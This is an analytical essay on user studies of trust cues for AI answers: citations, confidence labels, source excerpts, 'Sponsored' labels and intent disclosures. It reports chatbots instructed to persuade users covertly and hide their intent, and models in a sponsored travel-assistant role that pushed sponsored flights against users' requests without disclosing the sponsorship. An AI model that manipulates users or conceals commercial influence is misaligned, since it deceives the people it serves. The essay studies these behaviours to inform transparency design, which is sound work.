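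It's also hard to see how relevance could have affected participants so much, because they hovered over citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had them. For those few answers to lower the overall average by 0.268, participants would have had to rate each one nearly three points lower after discovering an irrelevant address. The gap may instead come from chance differences between the 87 people who got random citations and the 110 who got relevant ones. The experiment is reasonable evidence that citations raise trust, but it doesn't show whether irrelevant ones do.

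### When sources led to better answers

Neither experiment gave people much reason to check, since nothing depended on whether an answer was true. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used questions with right answers. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight of them, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. With each question, they saw a response from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The responses came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The links led to real, relevant pages that were generally accurate.

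The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's response | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with many of the wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding sources to a bare answer cut agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points. It raised agreement with right answers by 6 points, which was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was significant (p = 0.002). Chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the last two rows are closer to ordinary use. In those rows, sources cut agreement with wrong answers by 6 points.

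When Theta gave a bare wrong answer, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. They also thought Theta's answer was better justified and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. A survey of only people's feelings about Theta would have suggested that sources made them more gullible.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong and provided sources, people who opened one answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who didn't. Without sources, the figure was 19.5%. People decided for themselves whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. They also spent longer on the question, an average of 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1.

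Twenty-nine participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it had no sources, and one called this "a red flag". Almost nobody reacted that way when browsers stopped showing a company's name. Participants may have noticed the missing links more easily because they saw Theta's responses within a quarter of an hour, half with links and half without. Rejecting every unsourced answer isn't a very good rule, though, because some are right. People agreed with Theta's right answers least often when those answers had neither sources nor an explanation.

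Whether an assistant should explain its answers as well as cite sources depends on how often it is right. Adding an explanation to a sourced answer raised correct responses by 6.5 percentage points when Theta was right and lowered them by 8.7 when it was wrong. If an assistant is right a share *p* of the time, the explanation helps overall when

6.5*p* > 8.7(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.57.

If users responded as these participants did, an assistant that is right more than about 57% of the time would therefore leave them better informed on average by explaining its answers. Today's assistants exceed that accuracy on most factual questions, but explanations would also lead their users to accept more of the remaining errors.

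These results depend on good sources. Kim and colleagues caution that broken or irrelevant links might make people trust an answer more without helping them check it. The same would apply to real articles that don't support the answer, like some of those in the European broadcasters' 2025 audit.

### Whether doubt comes before or after checking

Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers less when they had hovered over the citations. Checking may have made people doubtful, but the researchers favour the explanation that doubtful people check more, which fits Baier's account. Another of their results supports this explanation. If irrelevant addresses had shaken people's confidence in the chatbot, those who hovered over a random citation should have trusted later answers less, but they did not. Opening a source might have had more effect, though, because a page reveals much more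 than its address.

Kim and colleagues, whose participants could read the pages, leave both explanations open, but judging from their figures, both seem partly true. Participants opened sources for 27% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, so they don't seem to have sensed beforehand which answers were wrong. People who clicked rated Theta's justification lower than people who didn't, by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale when Theta was right and by 0.79 points when it was wrong.

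If doubt prompted the clicks and the pages changed nobody's mind, the gaps for right and wrong answers should have been about the same. The gap was half a point larger for wrong answers, which suggests that reading the source made people think less of those answers. The smaller gap for right answers suggests that some people had doubts before they clicked.

Li and Aral found that people with more trust in an answer clicked slightly more and read for slightly less time, which seems to contradict the other studies. However, trust accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in either measure, and many of the clicks were on the rating buttons.

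A researcher could settle the question by requiring a random half of participants to open a source before rating the answer. The result matters for design because a link does little to protect people from a false claim that sounds right if they mostly check when they already have doubts. Few people would think to look up Dave's four-year rule, for example, because it sounds plausible.

### Labels for how certain an answer is

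An assistant can also mark how likely its answer is to be correct. The coloured highlighting in Li and Aral's experiment was a version of this. Green meant that Google had found similar content on the web, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or none. The colours were therefore a kind of provenance cue as well as a warning about uncertainty, because they showed whether a statement had outside support.

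Some answers had both green and orange, and others had only orange. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone. The averages suggest that orange alone caused nearly all of the drop in trust, although Li and Aral say that both versions lowered it. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, the overall drop of 0.16 would mean a drop of about 0.33 for orange alone and almost no change for the two colours together. No one saw green alone, so the experiment can't show whether a reassuring colour by itself would raise trust.

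Lower trust was arguably the right response, because the researchers had used orange to mark claims that other web pages contradicted. But the highlighting doesn't seem to have encouraged people to investigate, since they spent about five seconds less on each answer than the plain-text group did.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) used interviews, a survey and an experiment to study what people think of such labels. Four of the six authors list Meta affiliations, and one of the four also lists OpenAI. Both companies make chatbots and have an interest in how labels affect trust in them, although the results don't make the labels look especially effective.

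The eight people interviewed were Americans aged 16 to 29. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confidence" meant, and several changed their interpretation partway through the interview. If an assistant put "85% confident" beside the tyre rule, people like them might understand it in any of these ways:

- The rule has an 85% chance of being correct.
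- About 85% of the answer is accurate.
- About 85% of the answer comes from the page it cites.
- The assistant has already checked the answer and found it reliable.

The last reading is risky because it gives people a reason not to check. One participant said that a very confident answer would mean "you double-checked, you verified", so she wouldn't need to check it herself. The third reading is especially misleading for relayed content, because a summary could match Dave's page and deserve a score of 100% in that sense even if the rule on the page was wrong.

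In the survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, 94.7% said they checked chatbots' answers some of the time, most often by searching online or reviewing the sources provided. This is compatible with the low rates of checking in the experiments, since someone who checks one answer in twenty also checks "some of the time". Asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots were the least common methods, although CNTI's interviewees had favoured asking a second chatbot.

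Of those asked, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, and 59% said the same about everyday questions such as recipes.

### Small effects on first impressions

In the experiment, 5,151 American adults who used AI each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot's answer. It gave advice on a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and it was either right or wrong. The researchers added one of five indicators or none:

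- a line of text reading high or low confidence
- a more prominent speech bubble with the same information
- a percentage (85% or 30%)
- icons for sources
- source icons together with wording such as "Plant experts agree"

Participants rated the chatbot, then learned whether its answer was correct and rated it again.

The indicators made little difference even at first. Trust was 0.13 standard deviations higher with the text label than with the percentage, and 0.16 higher with source icons than with the percentage. The largest reported gap was in people's overall impression of the chatbot, which was 0.2 standard deviations higher with source icons than with the speech bubble. With a gap of that size, a random person who saw the icons would have a better impression than a random person who saw the bubble about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the two worked equally well. No two indicators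 differed significantly in perceived accuracy. People who saw an indicator often gave ratings no different from those of people who saw none.

The confidence level shown on a label had a somewhat clearer effect. People rated answers labeled high confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those labeled low confidence 3.62. Right and wrong answers in the same analysis also averaged 3.77 and 3.62. The researchers had assigned the labels regardless of whether the answers were right, so these uninformative labels shifted people's ratings as much as the answers' actual correctness did. Labels could therefore help a little if well calibrated and do about as much harm if badly calibrated.

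Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust or on their overall impression. Correctness now had a very large effect on trust, of 1.9 standard deviations. Warren and colleagues conclude that people judge chatbots on accuracy in the end. That seems true, but this result isn't strong evidence against the labels, because they are meant to help readers who don't yet know whether the answer is right. The more serious problem is that the labels did so little at that earlier stage.

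Warren and colleagues also suggest that confident mistakes damage trust more, so labels should err on the side of caution. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and 0.41 after low-confidence ones, counting right and wrong answers together. But people shown high confidence were generally more favourable at the start, so some of the difference may be because their trust had more room to fall.

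Participants saw only a screenshot, so the source icons could signal that evidence existed, but nobody could open the sources to check it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether links help people who use them. Participants also didn't have to act on the answer, and someone about to take a blood pressure drug might pay more attention to a low-confidence label.

### Showing the source's own words

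Several of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to see excerpts from a source beside the claims that relied on it. Readers could then check a claim without having to open the page and search for the relevant sentence.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents software for researchers that breaks an AI's answer into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in the source papers. Clicking on a claim shows the matching passage. The display also flags statements that seem to lack support and lists relevant points from the papers that the answer left out.

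In the test, 26 NASA researchers edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, using PaperTrail for one and a simpler display for the other. The simpler display also showed the source's exact words when someone clicked on a sentence. The test compares claim-by-claim matching with ordinary excerpts, so it can't show whether excerpts are better than plain links.

The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft each person kept. After removing common words such as "the", they counted how many words had to be added, deleted or replaced to turn the draft into the final version:

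reliance = 1 − (number of changes ÷ number of words in the longer version).

A score of 1 means the person changed nothing of substance.

| Measure | Simpler display | PaperTrail | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Mental workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | 0.838 |
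| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Clicks | 8.3 | 12.5 | 0.137 |

PaperTrail made people trust the AI less than the simpler display did, but they kept about as much of its text. They also found PaperTrail harder to use, although they didn't report a greater workload. People who trusted the AI more also kept more of its draft when they used the simpler display (a correlation of 0.57), but there was almost no such relationship with PaperTrail (0.06).

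Time pressure probably explains some of this gap between trust and behaviour. Participants had about 20 minutes per draft, and the software took around 90 seconds to answer each question. One wrote that the time limit made them rely on the AI more and check less. With only 26 people, the study could also have missed a moderate change in editing. And keeping the draft isn't always a mistake, because someone who checks a sentence and finds it accurate has no reason to change it. One participant made no edits but had asked several questions to check the facts. A better measure would count the errors left in the final text.

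The results cover only the 26 people who managed to use PaperTrail. The researchers excluded another 12 who finished the study but rushed through without using the software's features, typed nonsense, or gave up on the slow responses. These exclusions make sense for testing what PaperTrail can do, but they leave out some of the people least likely to check anything.

*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) reports a larger change in people's judgments. The study's 21 participants compared pairs of AI answers, one better than the other, and chose the one they trusted more. They then saw the same pair with added information, such as passages from the sources, links from each statement to its source, or a note on how fully the answer covered the topic. Participants preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without this information and in 165 with it.

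That result is weaker support for showing source text than it appears, because the worse answers also carried notices about their faults. Participants who read in one notice that the answer had "no traceable origin" were practically told which answer to prefer. Participants also judged each pair twice in a row, so some may have guessed that the researchers expected them to change their minds. The six people who completed the whole set of comparisons supplied 180 of the 300 judgments.

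Some participants ignored sources when a question was a matter of opinion. Others preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Even with the notices, participants did not prefer the better answer in 45% of comparisons.

Simpler designs may work better outside a laboratory. According to Warren and colleagues, fact-checking research has found that people engage more with evidence when they can open it within the page, for example from a dropdown button, than when they have to follow a link. PaperTrail offered far more than a dropdown, and one participant complained of being able to read only a line or two at a time.

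The matching of evidence to sources also has to be reliable. PaperTrail flags evidence as unsupported when its wording differs too much from the source's, but two sentences can use nearly the same words and contradict each other. An exact excerpt from the source is safer because readers can compare it with the claim themselves.

Even an exact excerpt only helps a reader check whether the assistant reported the source correctly. An excerpt from Dave's page would make the four-year rule look better supported, so the reader would still need to see the shop's name beside the excerpt.

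## Labels for sponsored and persuasive chatbot messages

Even with the shop's name beside an excerpt, readers can't tell whether Dave's Tyres paid to appear there or whether someone instructed the assistant to favour it. A sponsorship label marks an item that someone has paid to promote. An intent disclosure states what a system has been instructed to make the user think or do, and for whom. Regulators have mostly chosen a simpler notice, the AI-identity label, which tells users that they are talking to a machine. Two large experiments in 2026 tested these notices on people talking to persuasive chatbots and got quite different results.

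### A chatbot that recommends books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American eBook readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly picked a fifth of the displayed books to treat as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

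Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one version, the chatbot put a sponsored book first in each set of five but used the catalogue's own descriptions. In the other three, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose sponsored books. In one of these, they also warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and put a "Sponsored" label beside each of those books. In another, they also instructed the chatbot to keep people from noticing the persuasion.

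| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot, no label | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot, concealing its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. The five models gave similar results.

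### Whether the chat itself added trust

People chose sponsored books only 4.4 percentage points more often with the neutral chatbot than with the search page, a difference that could easily be chance. This is evidence against a simple transfer of trust, in which people take whatever an assistant puts first as its recommendation and follow it.

The experiment only partly tests credibility transfer, because the chatbot relayed all the books. If that had made people trust every book a little more, the sponsored share would have stayed the same. But this is unlikely too, given what participants did when they were offered a $1 bonus to give up the book they had chosen. Of those who had used the search page, 33.1% kept the book, compared with 30.3% of those who had used the neutral chatbot. The two groups were also equally confident that the book would suit them. People rated the chatbot as a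 better experience than the search page, so they seem to have liked it without valuing its books more.

The large effect came from what the persuasive chatbot wrote. Its descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of other books, and nearly always more enthusiastic, but it rarely invented facts. It also made the other books less appealing by adding caveats or describing them so blandly that readers had no reason to want them. These two tactics predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored book did, but they may not have caused the difference, because the chatbot controlled when they were used.

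Trust in the chatbot may have made its sales pitch more effective. To test this, the researchers would have needed to show the same pitch elsewhere, such as on the search page or in a publisher's advertisement. Without that comparison, the 61.2% figure could be due only to good copywriting competing with dull descriptions of the alternatives.

### AI summaries of customer reviews

A smaller experiment on shopping seems to show that people do trust text more when an AI relays it. Seventy participants read either customer reviews of common products or AI summaries of those reviews. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, people who read positive summaries said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the original reviews.

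However, the two groups read different words. A summary can drop a complaint or move the praise to the beginning, and it is usually easier to read than a rambling review. Live Science reports that the models changed the sentiment of reviews in 26.5% of cases. But they didn't generally make products sound better. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa et al., 2025), the paper behind the article, reports that the most common change in Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral. The gap in buying therefore needs another explanation, which could be the summaries' clarity, their omissions, or trust in the AI.

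A later experiment controlled the content better. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 Americans four products from Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read each product's description, then saw an AI summary and a set of customer reviews, one after the other, and gave an opinion at each step. Either source could be positive or negative. When a product needed an opposite summary, the researchers kept the original's structure and reversed its judgments.

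Contrary to Wang and colleagues' prediction, the AI summaries did not influence people more than the reviews did. When the two disagreed, people sided more with the reviews. The summaries had more influence when people read them first, so an online shop that puts the summary above the reviews gives the summary an advantage that needn't involve any trust in AI. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. The Facebook users who thought the news outlet mattered most to them had also misjudged what influenced them.

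### How much the "Sponsored" label could have done

Labelling the persuasive chatbot's books cut the choice of sponsored ones from 61.2% to 55.5%. Since 20% of choices would fall on sponsored books by chance, it makes sense to compare the excess over 20%:

61.2 − 20 = 41.2 points without the label, and 55.5 − 20 = 35.5 points with it.

The label therefore removed 5.7 of 41.2 points, or about 14% of the excess. Salvi and colleagues report that this difference is not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the label had no effect. The two percentages have standard errors of 2.4 and 2.5 points, so the standard error of the difference is

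√(2.4² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5 points.

The 95% interval runs from a rise of 1 point to a fall of nearly 13, so the data are compatible with a label that has no effect and with one that removes about 30% of the excess. A stricter interval, adjusted for the researchers' ten comparisons, extends to a fall of 15 points, or 37% of the excess. The researchers had planned the study to detect differences of about 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

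The study does rule out the possibility that the label solves the problem. Even if it had lowered the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 13 points, nearly half would still have chosen one.

The researchers tested the unlabelled chatbot in January 2026 and the labelled one in a separate study in February, but these calculations treat the two groups as if people had been randomly assigned to them from one pool. The groups were probably similar, because the researchers recruited them in the same way and only weeks apart, but the calculated interval doesn't allow for any difference between them.

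Concealment reduced the chatbot's sales more than the label did. When the chatbot had to avoid suspicion, it wrote less one-sidedly, with fewer flat descriptions of the other books, and the excess fell by half, to 20.7 points. In this experiment, a seller who cared only about sales would have done better to promote the books openly and label them. But a seller who also worried about complaints might prefer concealment, because it still doubled how often people chose sponsored books and hardly anyone noticed the promotion.

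### What the detection scores mean

The detection scores probably make people look less observant than they were. After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any "bias" in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the system had favoured. Their score was the share of those picks that were sponsored, and everyone who said no got zero.

With the labels in place, 39.9% of participants reported bias, and on average 87.3% of the books they named were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues conclude that nearly two thirds of participants failed to identify the promoted books despite the labels. But someone could have read every label and still reported no bias because they didn't consider open advertising to be bias. The researchers suggest something similar, that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to the way the chatbot was arguing.

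Asking "Which of these books were sponsored?" would have shown how many people noticed the labels. Without that question, we can't tell whether the labels failed mostly because people overlooked them or because people saw them and didn't care.

Participants had a second chance to swap their book for $1 after the researchers explained the experiment and revealed which books were sponsored. Of the about 155 people in the labelled group who had kept their book, 23 now took the money, while three people who had taken the money now chose the book. The net change was about the same as in the unlabelled group. The explanation evidently led some people to reconsider when the labels had not, although most kept their choice.

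### Quoting the chatbot's instructions

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested much more detailed notices. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults rated their support for one of 60 policies, talked to a chatbot that argued for it, and rated their support again. The chatbot presented itself as part of a campaign for the policy. It relied on facts and evidence, and had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

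The researchers varied only the notice. One group saw none. Before the chat, a second group saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that the chatbot was not a person, and a banner then stayed up throughout the conversation. A third group saw the same card with added text that began "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The added text named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and said that the chatbot would not admit its purpose. This group's banner repeated that the chatbot aimed to change the user's opinion.

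| Notice | Average rise in support, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI-identity label | 13.1 points |
| AI-identity label and intent disclosure | 6.3 points |

The AI-identity label made no difference, and this null result is much firmer than the one for the "Sponsored" label. After adjustment, the effect on support was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval of about 2 points either way. Participants noticed the label, and 97.8% correctly recalled it afterwards, but it told them something they already knew, since 98% or 99% of every group said they had been talking to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% wrongly remembered one.

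The intent disclosure cut the chatbot's effect roughly in half, by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who saw the disclosure argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't noticeably angrier. They didn't leave sooner, and they sent slightly more messages than people who saw no notice.

Some of the reduction may be underreporting, because people who have just read that a chatbot is trying to change their opinion may not want to look easily led. The disclosure could also have made people discount good evidence. The experiment didn't measure whether they ended up better informed, so a smaller shift in opinion isn't necessarily an improvement. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments might want to use such chatbots to inform people, and that participants who saw the disclosure also judged the campaign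 more harshly.

### What European law requires

The AI-identity label in the experiment follows Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required companies that provide chatbots and similar systems to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI. The article doesn't prescribe a particular design, and the researchers chose a more prominent notice than many companies are likely to use. The experiment finished two days before the requirement took effect.

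The duty may still be useful where people could mistake an AI for a human, which hardly anyone did in this experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also caution that their results don't apply to AI-generated posts in a social media feed, where readers may not know who or what made them.

An AI-identity label is of little use for relayed content. It identifies the proximate source (the assistant), which ChatGPT users already know, but not the distal source (where the content originated). An assistant could state in every answer that it is an AI and still repeat a tyre shop's claim without attribution.

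Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest a different European law, on political advertising, as a model. It requires advertisers to mark political ads, name the sponsor, and explain how they chose the recipients if they used personal data. The law concerns who is behind a message and what that party is doing, though it doesn't cover chatbots.

### Why one notice worked better than the other

The "Sponsored" label removed 14% of the chatbot's effect, and the intent disclosure removed about half. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the label's true reduction could plausibly be 30% or more, but even the strictest interval for that reduction stays below half.

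The notices differed in what they disclosed, which probably matters. In the book experiment, the warning disclosed that the chatbot would promote some products, and the label showed which ones. Neither disclosed that the chatbot would also make the other books sound dull, so a reader who saw a lukewarm description of an unsponsored novel had no reason to think the chatbot had been instructed to write it that way. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) argues more generally that users can't discount influence they can't perceive. The intent disclosure, by contrast, quoted the chatbot's instructions and applied to everything the chatbot wrote.

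The decisions were also different. Someone who learns that a chatbot is campaigning has a reason to resist, since they may not want a campaign to choose their views, but they may reasonably buy a book they know is sponsored if it sounds enjoyable. People also bring their own opinions to a political argument, while they may know nothing about five unfamiliar novels except what the chatbot has written.

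The experiments also measured influence in different ways. Support for a policy can move by a few points, while a person either picks a book or doesn't. If the chatbot's description makes a sponsored book seem far better than the runner-up, a label could make the reader sceptical enough to halve that advantage without changing which book they pick.

Comparing two studies that differed in so many ways can't separate these explanations. The best next step would be to repeat the book experiment with an intent disclosure, such as "This chatbot has instructions to make sponsored books sound better than the others." The disclosure might work less well than it did for politics, because people already expect sellers to promote their products.

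### A warning about flattery that did less

A third experiment suggests that describing a chatbot's behaviour isn't always enough. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the user had done as justified. One group saw no notice, a second was told only that the chatbot was an AI, and a third saw a banner with the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw the same warning with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

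The AI-identity label again had no detectable effect. The warnings about flattery lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not significantly reduce people's belief that they had been in the right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship.

The gap that Ibrahim and colleagues describe between what people think of an AI and how much it influences them is less clear than they suggest. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, only a little less than the smaller effects on trust, and the intervals include reductions of up to 0.20. The warnings may therefore have helped slightly, though probably less than the political intent disclosure, which reduced persuasion by 0.25 standard deviations.

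The wording may explain some of this. The label used the phrase "may agree with" you, although the chatbot had instructions to take the user's side every time. The political disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions and named the opinion at issue. But the subject could matter just as much, because people generally like to hear that they were right and have less reason to resist a chatbot that agrees with them than one promoting a policy.

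### Limits of intent disclosure

The notice in the political experiment was tested under favorable conditions. Participants had to keep the card on screen for at least ten seconds, which most people using a shopping assistant would not tolerate at every visit. They also saw it only once, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices, as it does with other repeated warnings. They tested one model and one style of persuasion, on policies they had chosen because an earlier chatbot had changed minds about them. The disclosure included the goal, the method and the instruction to conceal, so it isn't clear which part produced the effect.

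The notice was also true, because the researchers who wrote it had instructed the chatbot themselves. A company would have to report its own instructions, and might describe a sales chatbot as one that "helps you find the right product". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. That could work for a company that can be found and penalized.

Intent disclosure would not work for the fake account notices and malware guides in earlier cases, because the people behind them would never disclose their purpose. The assistant's maker can't quote an attacker's instructions to users unless its software has found them. Intent disclosure is therefore mainly a remedy for messages from sponsors and from companies that run chatbots. Text from strangers needs a label that the assistant's software can apply without the author's cooperation, such as the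 name of the source website.

### How assistants mark advertisements today

In early 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, which can appear on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. The company promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that ads would be "clearly labeled as sponsored" and visually separate from the answer. In June it replaced "Sponsored" with "Ad", according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads To Compete With Google Maps* (2026). The label also moved from the top left of the ad box to the right, according to SEO Day's *ChatGPT Ads* (2026), an article on a marketing site. "Ad" is the plainer word, but a shorter label may be easier to miss. Neither article reports a test of what users notice.

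Most ads in ChatGPT appear below an answer. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced a larger format with several pictures, which appears while users wait for ChatGPT to generate an image. Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) describes this as bringing advertising into the processing time between prompts.

On its help page, OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers can't shape, rank or alter ChatGPT's answers. But Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model works out what the user wants over several messages and helps select a matching ad. An ad that fits the question closely might look like part of ChatGPT's advice. OpenAI says an ad is not an endorsement, but on a page that few users are likely to read.

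If OpenAI keeps answers and ads apart, the 61.2% from the book experiment doesn't apply to ChatGPT. Its ads are closer to the version in which the chatbot only placed sponsored books first, which had little effect. Ads in a separate box are also easier to label, because the box contains everything the advertiser paid for. When a sponsor can influence the answer itself, a label beside the sponsored product doesn't cover the unfavourable things the assistant writes about competing products.

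Other companies have also put ads beside AI answers. In 2024, Google introduced ads labeled "Sponsored" in its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google extended these ads to desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by that December.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, propose a way to keep ads separate within an answer. The model would write the answer without advertising, and the software would then insert finished, labeled ads between paragraphs. Since the advertiser would write each ad in advance, the chatbot company could check it for false claims, and the model could not embellish it. Xu and colleagues note that American consumer protection policy already treats an ad as deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it is independent.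 In their small survey of 48 people, 64.6% considered ads in AI answers unacceptable and only 4.2% acceptable.

Leaving disclosure to the model would be risky. Maier and colleagues gave twelve models the role of a travel assistant whose company had a sponsorship deal with certain airlines. In one test, the user had already asked to book a flight with a different airline. The ten models with openly downloadable weights still brought up a sponsored flight in 42% of trials, and in 72% of those cases they didn't make the sponsorship clear. In the book experiment, the software added the labels, so disclosure didn't depend on the model.

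Users can also reduce a sponsor's influence by changing what they ask for. In another test, the models had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user's message first asked for a neutral comparison table. For two older OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53.0% to zero. The test measured only what the models recommended and involved no real customers. Its sponsorship instruction was also milder than the one in the book experiment, so a model told to sell hard might slant the table as well.

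Few people would think to ask for such a table unless they suspected that someone had paid for the recommendation. An intent disclosure could give them reason to suspect this, and could include a button that requests the table.
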